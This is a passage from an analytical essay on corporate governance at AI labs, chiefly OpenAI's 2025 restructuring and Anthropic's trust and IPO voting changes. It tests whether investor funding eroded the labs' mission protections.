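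Altman had his own reason to want a weaker nonprofit, since it had dismissed him in 2023. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* dates the first news of his restructuring plan to September 2024, shortly before the $6.6 billion round closed. The timing is too close to show whether investors or managers thought of the plan first. The public record supports the narrower conclusion that investors demanded an end to the caps, while management and the board proposed ending nonprofit control as well.

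In April 2025, Hedley and colleagues argued that OpenAI had never explained why simplifying its capital structure required the nonprofit to give up control. Later that year, OpenAI simplified the structure and the nonprofit kept control.

### How two attorneys general changed the plan

OpenAI could not reorganize as freely as an ordinary company because its parent was a charity. In Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in this case are all of humanity. California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

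Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings opened her review in October 2024, the month of the $6.6 billion round, and hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis to examine the deal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) says that OpenAI first wanted to remove the nonprofit from overseeing the business, and changed course after "engagement and prompting" from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. An attorney general has an interest in taking credit, but OpenAI (2025) had given much the same explanation in May, saying it made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with both offices.

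The investors' deadline may have strengthened the position of the attorneys general. OpenAI stood to lose billions if their review ran past the end of the year, while they could take as long as they needed.

OpenAI kept nonprofit control because public officials objected after the people who held the mission lock proposed to loosen it. The two main objections to the capital ratchet, that revenue can cover a lab's costs and that rival investors can offer better terms, don't explain this outcome.

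In May 2025, Altman gave employees a different reason for dropping the caps, saying that capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not with many strong competitors. This is a reasonable argument about how much profit any one lab will earn, but a less convincing explanation of the timing, since investors had already required a simpler capital structure as a condition of billions of dollars in funding.

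Under the terms it agreed with the California Attorney General (2025), the nonprofit can do more than appoint the company's directors. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its stated mission, sell itself or most of its assets, or create new kinds of shares that can vote for directors. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may attend all the company's board meetings but can't be a company director.

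The nonprofit's control over the board may be weaker than the summaries suggest. The agreement gives the nonprofit the "sole power" to appoint directors, but does not describe its power to remove them as "sole." An exception for issuing Class B shares in acquisitions suggests that those shares carry some kind of vote on directors. Even if other shareholders can help remove a director, however, only the nonprofit can choose the replacement.

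### What the nonprofit gave up

*Not for Private Gain* listed six safeguards that OpenAI's original plan put at risk. The table shows what happened to each under the terms OpenAI accepted in October 2025.

| Safeguard before the reorganization | Position afterwards |
|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the mission | On safety and security only; on other matters the company's directors balance the two |
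| Attorneys general can enforce the leaders' duty to the mission | They can against the nonprofit's directors, but the company's directors owe the public no such duty |
| Investors' profits have a cap | Gone |
| Most directors are independent | Kept, though California's terms don't expressly forbid them to own shares |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | The nonprofit has a right to use the company's technology |
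| OpenAI will stop competing and assist a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Still in the OpenAI Charter, which the company must publish |

The limit on the mission-only rule matters because many important decisions, such as what to charge, whom to serve first and whether to show advertising, are not about safety. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, said in *Why OpenAI's Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development* (Frazier, 2025) that the May plan would end OpenAI's enforceable duty to put the public above profit. California's later terms addressed his concern for safety decisions but not for others. The 2019 company's operating agreement had put the mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit in all decisions.

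Microsoft also obtained a change to its contract with OpenAI. The earlier version let OpenAI end Microsoft's access to new technology by declaring that it had developed AGI. Transformer reports that an independent panel must now verify any such declaration. OpenAI can therefore no longer cut off its largest outside shareholder on its own judgment. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

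In return, Microsoft gave up the exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing and any claim to OpenAI's consumer hardware. Its rights to OpenAI's research methods will also end by 2030, even if nobody has verified AGI by then. Microsoft had a strong position in the talks because OpenAI could hardly replace Microsoft's old profit rights with shares unless Microsoft agreed, but OpenAI still recovered some freedom that it had sold in earlier years.

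The loss of the caps is easier to judge with a simple calculation. Suppose OpenAI eventually pays out a total of X, and the caps would have limited investors and employees to K. If they had been first in line, the nonprofit would have received X − K under the old rules. With 26% of the shares it receives 0.26X. The two amounts are equal when

X = K/0.74 ≈ 1.35K.

The nonprofit does better with shares if total payouts are smaller than this, and worse if they are larger. In 2019 OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it owed investors and staff. If X were ten times K, the nonprofit would have received 90% of X under the old rules. The new structure therefore pays the nonprofit more if OpenAI is a moderate success, but far less if it succeeds on the scale its founders had in mind, which the caps were meant to deal with.

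A warrant could restore some of the difference. OpenAI says the nonprofit will receive "significant additional equity" if the company's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI's description doesn't include an amount, so it's unclear how much of the old claim the warrant would replace.

### What Musk's lawsuit settled

Musk sued, accusing OpenAI's leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He asked the court to undo the reorganization, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and make OpenAI and Microsoft give up as much as $180 billion (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

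After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-member jury took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to find that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk said he would appeal.

The jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit purpose (Fortune, 2026) or on the claim that Microsoft had helped it do so (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*). The verdict is therefore not evidence either way on whether the changes were proper.

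The arguments at trial are more useful on the question of cause. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers said it had never made a binding promise to remain purely a nonprofit, and that the enormous cost of developing advanced AI made a more commercial structure necessary. The cost argument, which OpenAI used as a defense, is close to the capital ratchet's first two premises. Musk can't easily deny the need for capital, because one version of his own 2018 proposal would have given him most of a for-profit OpenAI.

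The verdict also shows how legal time limits can make a concession permanent. The jury found that any harm to Musk came before cutoff dates between August 2021 and August 2022, depending on the claim. Hardly anyone knew then how valuable OpenAI's profits might become, and by the time the stakes were obvious, it was too late for an early donor to sue. An attorney general who watches from the start is more likely to prevent a change than a private plaintiff is to undo it later.

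### The critics' case and OpenAI's reply

Ebrahim argues that OpenAI's board abandoned its safety mission and that the attorneys general let it happen. He points out that in its tax filing for 2022, OpenAI described its aim as AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In its filing for 2024, OpenAI said only that AGI should benefit all of humanity.

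This change matters less than it may seem. *Not for Private Gain* cites OpenAI's articles of incorporation from April 2020, which already used the shorter wording, so the tax form only adopted wording that had been in OpenAI's legal purpose for several years. Jesse Fried told Gioino that he doesn't expect the missing word to make a huge difference, because the nonprofit must still focus on safety and can veto decisions that affect it.

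Ebrahim also confuses cash-flow rights with control rights when he writes that the nonprofit, by keeping only 26% of the shares, in effect gave up nearly three-quarters of its control. His comparison with Health Net, a Californian health insurer, is more useful. When Health Net stopped being a nonprofit in 1992, regulators required 80% of its equity to go to a charitable foundation. OpenAI's nonprofit could probably not have received as much, because OpenAI had already promised much of its future profit to investors, but the example shows that regulators can insist on far more than a quarter.

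His strongest point is that nearly the same people sit on both boards and would have to oversee themselves. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, goes further, telling The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the business. The old board did try to use its power in 2023, but it failed, so the attempt does little to rebut him.

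The attorneys general tried to reduce the overlap by requiring a second director to serve only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the reorganization, by late October 2026. This was one of the few changes that would make the nonprofit more independent. In November, OpenAI's public account of its structure still described the move as a future one and named only Zico Kolter as serving solely on the nonprofit's board, though OpenAI may not have updated that passage.

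OpenAI answers that the mission needs money and the new structure supplies it. Before the reorganization, it said the nonprofit would keep control and own a stake worth over $100 billion, which would grow with the company. So far this has proved correct. Even if later funding rounds reduced the stake to about 22%, it was worth around $275 billion at the November 2026 valuation, roughly twice its value a year earlier.

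Hedley and colleagues would disagree, since they argued that no sale price could make up for losing control of a leading AI company, because a charity can't buy that much influence anywhere else. But they were objecting to the 2024 plan, which OpenAI later dropped, and the nonprofit ended up with both the shares and the right to appoint the board. OpenAI's reply is therefore a much stronger defense of the 2025 terms than it would have been of the 2024 plan. However, OpenAI accepted the 2025 terms only after officials had objected to the earlier plan.

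The capital ratchet argument fits what happened to OpenAI's profit caps. OpenAI needed money, investors made their money conditional on a simpler structure, and the caps have not returned even though OpenAI now has large savings. The argument is a poor fit for the nonprofit's control, because that control survived the three largest funding rounds in OpenAI's history, and the 2025 terms added a written rule that safety decisions must ignore profit.

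### Whether the 2025 terms will last

The terms could still be loosened. In June 2026, Fried thought OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to modify them if they got in the way of a listing. "Sam Altman seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants," he told Gioino.

Fried thinks the shareholder override makes Anthropic's arrangement workable because it gives the trustees a reason not to go too far. OpenAI's shareholders have no such power over the nonprofit, so he reasons that public investors might demand a larger discount from OpenAI, or that OpenAI's managers might tell the attorneys general that investors would.

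Events since June have made that argument harder to defend. Anthropic's record share sale showed that investors will buy shares in at least one company with a mission lock. OpenAI has postponed its own listing, so it has not yet publicly faced the difficulty that Fried's forecast depends on.

OpenAI's agreement with California can end only if both sides consent in writing. But the agreement lets the nonprofit decide whether to give up the special shares that carry its power. The nonprofit must give California at least 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or to any charter amendment that would weaken those shares. The notice gives the attorney general time to hire experts at the nonprofit's expense and to go to court, but not the power to veto the decision. Delaware also secured advance notice of significant governance changes.

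The attorneys general would also have economic interests to consider alongside the mission. The California agreement refers to OpenAI's thousands of jobs in the state, its tax payments and its plans to expand there, and it commits OpenAI to keeping its headquarters in California, subject to its directors' legal duties. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor might care more about a large local employer's stock market listing than Jennings or Bonta cared about its fundraising deadline.

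## What happened to Anthropic's protections as it raised money

Critics of the capital ratchet argument cite Anthropic more often than any other lab, because its trust gained board seats while its funding rounds grew from millions of dollars to tens of billions. The table shows how many seats each group had the right to fill at each main round. The last column covers ordinary shareholders, including the founders.

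| Date | Money raised | Trust | Investors | Ordinary shareholders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $124 million | 0 | Not public | Not public |
| May 2023 | $450 million | 0 (first seat due in September) | 1 | Not public |
| November 2024 | $4 billion from Amazon | 3 of 5 | 1 | 1 |
| February 2026 | $30 billion | 4 of 7 | 1 | 2 |
| By June 2026 | $65 billion | 4 of 7 | 1 | 2 |
| November 2026 | $119.5 billion, including the founders' own sales | 4 of 7 (one needs a committee's consent) | 0 | 3 (Founder LLC has most of the votes) |

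Anthropic's protections did not weaken as it raised more money, as measured by the right to choose directors. The November 2026 share sales raised about 265 times as much as the 2023 round. Over the same period, the trust went from no board seats to four of seven, while investors kept one seat until the listing and then lost it. The $65 billion round, which valued the company at just under $1 trillion according to The Decoder's *Claude maker Anthropic files for IPO with the SEC*, did not change the division of seats.

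### How fundraising brought the trust's majority forward

Anthropic said in 2023 that the documents for its 2021 round already provided for a "Long-Term Benefit Committee," which would elect its first director in 2023. The company redesigned the committee as a trust in the meantime. When the May 2023 round closed, Anthropic issued the Class T stock to the trust and created a board seat for investors.

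The trust would gain its board seats in stages, with the last stage coming before May 2027 if Anthropic raised $6 billion early enough. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reports that the trust could elect two of five directors from July 2024 and three from that November. The last stage came eight months after the board confirmed the $6 billion, so the board probably confirmed it around March 2024, when Amazon was completing a $4 billion investment. Raising money therefore brought the trust's majority forward by about two and a half years, the opposite of what the capital ratchet argument would predict.

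Later investors bought into a company that already had this schedule, so we can't tell whether they would have agreed to create it. But it stayed in place even though they had several chances to demand its removal while Anthropic needed their money.

The charter's statement of purpose has also been stable since an early change. Willison (2026) found that the 2021 version committed Anthropic to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity." The company soon changed this to the "long term benefit of humanity," and loops quotes the same purpose in October 2026.

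The trust's current right to elect four of seven directors dates from February 2026, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. When the board grew from five seats to seven, the trust's share of the seats fell slightly, from 60% to 57%, and ordinary shareholders' share rose from 20% to 29%. The investors' share fell from 20% to 14%, even though Anthropic raised $30 billion that month.

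### Seats the trust was slow to fill

The trust often took a long time to use its rights.

| Trust's director | Right to elect | Person chosen | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | September 2023 | Jay Kreps, May 2024 | 8 months |
| Second | July 2024 | Reed Hastings, May 2025 | 10 months |
| Third | November 2024 | Chris Liddell, February 2026 | 15 months |
| Fourth | February 2026 | Vas Narasimhan, by October 2026 | Under 8 months |

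The date for Liddell comes from Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026). Anthropic did not say in its announcement who had chosen him, and loops inferred by elimination that the trust had. Anthropic did say that the trust had appointed Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis.

From May 2025 the board had five members: Dario and Daniela Amodei, the investors' director Yasmin Razavi, Kreps and Hastings. The trust had the right to choose three of the five but had chosen only two. If the board stayed the same size, the trust could fill its third seat only by displacing someone, most likely one of the founders, since investors had a right to their own seat. Once the board expanded, the trust could fill that seat without anyone having to leave.

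When Liddell joined, the trust's appointees held three of the six filled board seats. If Narasimhan joined before Kreps resigned in May 2026, the trust's appointees were a majority for at most three and a half months. If he joined after she resigned, they had never been a majority as of early October, when her seat was still empty.

The trust also had trouble keeping its members. Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organization RAND, left that December, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano left the following April. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* criticized the trust in 2024 for not replacing either of them. Of the original five, only Neil "Buddy" Shah was still a trustee in October 2026.

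*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reports that the trust was down to three members in August 2026. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar had left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. The trust returned to four members when the physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October, according to *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026).

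Cuéllar's move points to a weakness that has little to do with investors. A trustee who owns no shares but might want a job at the company still has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. There is no evidence that this influenced Cuéllar.

No public evidence suggests that investors delayed the trust's appointments either. The trustees work part-time and had vacancies among themselves, so they may just have been slow. But the delay limits what we can learn from the case about the capital ratchet. In 2025, when Anthropic spent far more than it earned and relied on investors to make up the difference, the trust's appointees were a minority of the board. By the time the trust had chosen four directors, the company's operations were producing cash. Anthropic has therefore never had a trust-appointed board majority while it needed investors' money to pay the next year's bills.

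### An investor right that left the charter

One change did follow the pattern that the capital ratchet argument predicts. The March 2025 charter contained a clause, absent from the 2023 version, under which certain board decisions could require the approval of either the investors' director or at least 61% of the directors then serving. Those decisions were listed only in an Investors' Rights Agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

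The 61% threshold left the trust's directors one vote short, even when they were a majority of the board. On a full board of five, 61% is 3.05 directors, so a decision needed four votes, and the trust could choose three directors. On a board of seven, a decision needed five votes, and the trust could choose four directors. In both cases, the missing vote would have had to come from the investors' director or one of the founders. If the agreement's list included dismissing the chief executive, for example, the trust's directors could not have done it alone.

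Anthropic added this clause while it depended on investors to cover its losses. No public document shows who asked for it, but investors most likely did, since it gave their director a power that no other director had.

The clause was gone by September 2026, when Anthropic had well over $100 billion in savings. Loops found that the charter gave the investors' director only one special power, over certain issues of new shares, such as those for a new employee option plan. She could not veto these issues, but if Anthropic issued the shares without her approval, it would trigger anti-dilution provisions, which typically compensate earlier investors with extra shares.

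Investors may not have lost the right in September, though. The list of protected decisions was already in the unpublished agreement, and since 2024 Delaware law has clearly allowed a company to promise shareholders by contract not to take certain actions without a particular person's consent. So Anthropic could have deleted the rule from its charter and kept something similar in the agreement. Loops thinks the agreement probably still gave the investors' director some powers.

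A contractual right would be weaker in one respect, because a court can invalidate a board decision that violates the charter, whereas a company that breaks a contract usually faces damages or an injunction. But outsiders can get the charter from the state of Delaware and can't get a private agreement that way, so moving the right would have made the charter look better for the trust without changing much in practice.

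The listing makes this question less important. Under the final charter, general shareholders elect the three directors whom the trust doesn't choose, so investors no longer have their own director whose consent could be required. Agreements of this kind also usually end such consent rights when a company goes public. So Anthropic had probably reversed the concession by November 2026, even if it hadn't in September.

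This contradicts the fourth premise, that investors do not give back what they have obtained, but it isn't unusual. Most of the venture contracts that Kaplan and Stromberg studied also ended investors' special rights after a successful IPO. Unusually, though, Anthropic's founders finished the process with more power than they had before.

Some investors also have rights as suppliers. According to Zinner, their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw certain financing and what happens if it misses its rent, but he found no evidence that they had used these rights to pressure the company. The listing reduced this dependence slightly. Google and AMD had already promised Anthropic money under certain conditions, and it received $12.5 billion of that money when they bought shares, so it no longer has to meet any conditions to get that part.

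### What the founders gained in the listing

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes before the IPO. Weinberg and Pau reported in August that the company was preparing to give them some, partly because repeated funding rounds had left them with unusually small stakes. Dario Amodei owned only about 2% of the company, one of the lowest figures in decades for a founder taking his company public.

The prospectus figures in Financial Express show how much the new Class F share changed. The seven founders held about a quarter of the Class A stock before the IPO and about 22.5% afterwards. With one vote per share and nothing else, their voting power would have fallen to 22.5%. Instead, Founder LLC received 50.1% of the general vote and the founders' own shares added about 11%, for a total of about 61%. (This is more than the 57% calculated earlier because Anthropic has about 7.5 billion Class A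 shares, not 13 billion.)

All other Class A shareholders together have about 39% of the general vote. Zinner reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic's stock and Google 13.4%. Their Class N shares carry no general vote, although the two companies together own about 28% of Anthropic, far more than its founders do.

Other shareholders probably had to agree to this, because an amendment that gives one group a majority of the votes normally needs majority approval under the old rules. If the founders had roughly a quarter of the votes at that point, they needed support from investors, employees or both.

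Existing investors had good reasons to agree. An IPO would make their shares much easier to sell, and the founders could have refused to list the company without extra votes. Investors in technology companies are also used to founder control, and SpaceX had listed that June with extra votes for Elon Musk.

### Did investors lose, or did the founders win?

On the simplest interpretation, these changes contradict the capital ratchet. In the largest share sale in history, investors lost their board seat, their majority of the general vote and any special power their director still had. If each funding round gave investors more control, this one should have given them the most. The 2025 concession also disappeared after Anthropic's finances improved, as it would in ordinary bargaining.

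A defender of the argument could answer that Anthropic never capped its investors' profits, so it had less to concede than OpenAI. Anthropic's investors may have tolerated the trust because they already had what mattered most to them. This explains well why the two labs' investors behaved differently, but it doesn't support a prediction about control rights, since Anthropic's investors gained a right that mattered to the trust and then lost it.

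The other interpretation is that the IPO moved control towards the founders at the expense of both investors and the trust. Weinberg and Pau wrote that Anthropic planned to "balance the trust's powers" with new voting rights for its founders.

The seventh board seat supports this interpretation. Loops described four seats in the September charter that the trust could fill, and mentioned no consent requirement. Under the final charter, the trust needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control, to fill one of the four. It also needs the committee's consent to remove that director, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The unpublished Voting Agreement may already have contained a similar requirement. If it didn't, the number of directors the trust could choose by itself fell from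 four to three within two months. Trustees must also notify the committee before they appoint a new trustee.

The founders also gained power over the trust's existence. In 2025, shareholders could override the trust with 85% of the voting stock, or with separate majorities of the founders' shares and two groups of investors' shares. After the IPO, dissolving the trust takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority of voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). This is a safeguard because any one founder can block the dissolution, but the investor groups no longer vote separately.

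Roberto Tallarita, an assistant professor at Harvard Law School, described to NPR how the founders might use this power. If the trust wanted to hold back a very advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, he said, the founders and employees could ally against the trustees and "neutralize their control rights." Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of equity, an average of about $44 million each, so many would lose a lot of money if a delay reduced the share price.

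Giving the founders more votes reduced investors' formal power, but it may have partly served their interests. Each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, whereas the trustees receive a few hundred thousand dollars a year and no shares. Investors who can't control the company might well prefer control by people with large stakes to control by people with none. No public evidence shows that investors supported the change for this reason, and the founders' promise to give away 80% of their equity weakens the founders' financial motive.

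The founders' record also counts in their favor. They have kept the same public purpose in the charter almost since the beginning, and they designed the trust themselves. Anthropic has restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because the model can find security flaws. It has also chosen not to build image and video generators, which could have been profitable, according to the filing described by The Straits Times. That decision freed computing power for research and safety, although it may also have made business sense for a company short of capacity.

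Founder LLC's votes give the trust some protection too. Without them, public shareholders would elect three of the seven directors and could more easily organize against the trust's choices. But the trust elects its own directors through a separate class of stock, so it didn't need the founders to hold a majority of the general vote. Anthropic could also have protected the other three seats without requiring a committee's consent for one of the trust's four.

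The evidence about investors better supports the first interpretation. Their formal control clearly fell in November 2026, which no version of the capital ratchet about investors' control rights can explain. The second interpretation is right that the trust did not gain the control investors lost. Whether this makes the mission less safe depends on whether the founders would ever vote against it, and the seven of them have worked together for years and could share the same mistake.

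### The test that hasn't come yet

The trust has had the right to elect four directors only since February 2026. For most of that time, Anthropic could raise almost any amount it wanted, so directors rarely had to choose between the mission and money the company needed. Even a board that wasn't independent could have looked independent under those conditions.

The restrictions on Mythos are the best public example of Anthropic accepting a commercial cost. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them delay its release for several months, but that this happened when "they felt they were leading the pack." Anthropic restricted the model in April and released a related one to the public, with additional safeguards, about two months later, on 9 June. The case doesn't show what would have happened if a rival had already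 been selling a similar model, or if the founders had wanted to release Mythos sooner.

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, likewise expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*).

A takeover bid would also test Anthropic's protections. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022 even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company. As a PBC, Anthropic could weigh the public interest against the price. A bidder would also need the board's support and the founders' votes, but the board and founders might disagree about which buyer, if any, would be good for the mission.

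Disagreements between the trust and the founders may never become public. If the nominating committee rejected the trust's candidate for the seventh seat, for example, the trust could quietly choose someone else. Outsiders would see only the eventual appointment, perhaps after another long delay.

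## Other AI labs, and whether money was the cause

OpenAI and Anthropic differ in their founders, their legal forms and their success with customers, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. Looking at four more labs helps a little, since one has a rich parent company, one belongs to a dominant founder, and two raised billions of dollars before they had much to sell.

### DeepMind's bid for independence

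Google bought the London lab DeepMind in 2014 and has funded it since. DeepMind's managers later asked for more independence. Their proposals included a partial spinout and a legal structure used by nonprofit groups, according to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), which cites The Wall Street Journal. The managers reportedly argued that no single company should control the kind of powerful AI they were researching. Google reportedly answered that such a structure made no sense after all the money it had invested. Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended the talks in April 2021 and left reviewing DeepMind's work to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

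DeepMind's owners sold the whole company to Google in one deal, which left its managers with nothing to offer Google in exchange for independence. The managers also had no other investor to turn to. Money clearly mattered, but the case does not fit the capital ratchet, because DeepMind had no mission lock to lose and did not give up control through a series of funding rounds.

The lab has since moved closer to its parent. Google merged it with another Google AI team in 2023. In August 2026 DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped back from running it and became its chair, and his successor reports directly to Google's chief executive. In *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026), several engineers said they feared the firewall between the lab and Google was breaking down. A Google spokesperson disputed this and said DeepMind keeps its autonomy in research.

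### xAI's public benefit status

Elon Musk's xAI, funded by outside investors and Musk's own wealth, became a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023. According to The Decoder, state law required it to have an outsider assess its effect on society and the environment every year, and to publish a report. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relays CNBC's finding that xAI dropped the status in May 2024 and had not delivered the reports. The change drew little notice, and a year later Musk's own lawyer still called xAI a public benefit corporation, and Fortune (2025) listed it as one. Musk has since folded xAI into SpaceX, an ordinary for-profit company, as Malay Mail's *Musk grilled on AI profits at OpenAI trial* (2026) notes.

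xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month that it dropped its PBC status, which fits the capital ratchet. But there is no public evidence that an investor asked for the change, and it is hard to see why one would have, since Anthropic has raised far more as a PBC and xAI's investors gained no votes from the change.

A simpler explanation is that Musk controlled the company and didn't want the obligations. If computing costs played a part, it may have been through xAI's rush to build data centres. A month after dropping the status, xAI began using dozens of gas turbines to power its data centre in Memphis, and it later faced a lawsuit over air pollution. A company in that position might well prefer not to pay an outsider to assess its environmental record.

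### Two founders who raised billions early

Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Sam Altman, founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. The company said it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. Its valuation rose from $5 billion to $30 billion within months, when it had about 20 employees, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. This happened even though SSI had no revenue, which should have made it an easy target for investors who wanted control.

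In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a substantial stake in SSI. SSI said the deal would let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed only after SSI gave it "rare access" to its secret research. Even Sutskever, who believes that progress now depends more on new ideas than on scale, wanted much more computing power.

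His promise to release nothing may not last. In August, Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported that the company, which had raised $7 billion by then, might soon show a product. If SSI starts selling one before it has built superintelligence, it will have followed OpenAI, which said it launched its first product because it needed to raise more capital. No comparable statement links SSI's plans to its investors.

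Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, founded Thinking Machines Lab as a PBC in February 2025. Five months later it raised $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation from investors including Andreessen Horowitz, Nvidia and AMD, according to The Daily Upside's *Nvidia Partnership Hints at Big Ambitions for Former OpenAI Tech Chief’s Startup*. The investors bought about a sixth of the company, but Murati reportedly kept enough board votes to overrule all the other directors. Sutskever reportedly has strong control of SSI too, although the details aren't public.

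Murati's reported power is hard to reconcile with the lesson she drew from OpenAI's board crisis, that governance "should not hinge on one person". She said this in June 2026, as quoted in Observer's *Mira Murati Unveils Her Startup’s A.I. Model in First Interview Since OpenAI* (2026).

Thinking Machines is now a better test of the capital ratchet because its bargaining position has weakened. In January 2026, while the company was seeking a $50 billion valuation, Murati dismissed a co-founder and several researchers left, most of them for OpenAI. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* reports that some investors were "rattled."

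By September, Thinking Machines Lab was discussing a valuation of about $40 billion before the new money, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. Dina (2026), in *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise*, puts the planned round at $5 billion to $6 billion for 11% to 13% of the company. In November the lab was still preparing to raise $5 billion, and a third of its team had left, Стаценко reports in *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд*.

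Nvidia would have considerable leverage in such a round, because it would supply half the money and the lab has already agreed to install at least a gigawatt of Nvidia's hardware from 2027. Nvidia's chief executive has estimated that a gigawatt of data-centre capacity costs $50 billion to $60 billion to build, about ten times what the lab was trying to raise. Even if the lab rents the capacity and spreads the cost over many years, it will probably need investors again soon.

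The only visible cost to the lab so far has been a lower price. There are no reports that Murati has given up any votes, though private terms could have changed without the press finding out.

Neither SSI nor Thinking Machines is known to have a mission lock, so the founders could abandon the mission without anyone's approval. So far, their investors apparently haven't insisted on taking control from the founders, but these two cases can't show whether a trust or a nonprofit would survive the same pressure.

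### What each explanation predicts

Protections can weaken for reasons that have little to do with investors. The table shows what would distinguish each cause from the capital ratchet.

| Cause | When protections should weaken | What should change |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ratchet | In rounds when cash is short and few investors are willing | Terms that investors asked for |
| Founders' ambition | Whenever founders are strong, including years with plenty of cash | Power moves to founders, and investors may lose some too |
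| Staff who own shares | When a decision threatens the share price, especially before a sale | Directors back down after threats to resign |
| Competition | After a rival's advance, even at labs with a rich parent | Release dates and safety promises more than voting rights |
| Poor drafting | The first time someone tests the protection | Nothing new, because the gap was in the original text |
| Political pressure | After an investigation, an election or a new law | Terms that officials asked for, even at labs with plenty of cash |

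Several causes can operate at once, and one can produce another. But showing that a lab raised money and weakened a protection in the same year isn't enough to support the capital ratchet argument, since xAI did both.

### Competition at a lab with a rich parent

DeepMind is the obvious place to look for the effects of competition, because Google could pay for its research without selling shares in the lab. According to a book review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a book about Demis Hassabis and DeepMind, AI companies seemed fairly cautious about releasing new models until late 2022. OpenAI then rushed to release ChatGPT because of a false rumor that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Mallaby concludes that once consumers embraced ChatGPT, "the incentives for gradualism crumbled." Hassabis told him "This is wartime" five months later.

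Google owned DeepMind both before and after ChatGPT came out, so the change of pace can be explained by competition but not by ownership alone. Competition can't explain why DeepMind failed to win independence, because Alphabet had ended those talks about 19 months before ChatGPT's release. Google's control of the money better explains that failure.

The test is imperfect because Google had a search business to defend and may have rushed DeepMind to protect its profits. A lab without such an owner might have rushed less. A well-funded lab not owned by a profit-seeking company would be a better comparison, but there isn't one at the frontier.

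Competition can also come first and create the need for money, as it did at OpenAI. *The humiliating cross-examination of Elon Musk* (Legum, 2026) describes a 2016 email in which Musk worried that DeepMind was "moving very fast" and wrote that making OpenAI a nonprofit might have been a mistake. OpenAI had no investors to please then. The next year, its founders considered a for-profit subsidiary while looking for enough funding to compete with Google, according to *Visibly irritated on stand, Musk defends his financial commitment to OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026).

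Musk testified that he needed control of the new company partly because he "was providing almost all the money" (Delouya and Gold, 2026, *Musk testifies for a second day*). This fits the third premise of the capital ratchet better than most of what happened later, since cash was short and the one main funder asked for control. The other founders refused, so his demand did not produce a concession.

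But Musk was a founder as well as a funder, and an ambitious founder would have asked for the same thing. He suspected the other founders of ambition too, telling the court they wanted "as much shareholder ownership as possible." He also threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless it firmly committed to staying a nonprofit, so a funder can use money to defend a mission lock as well as to remove it.

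### Founders and staff

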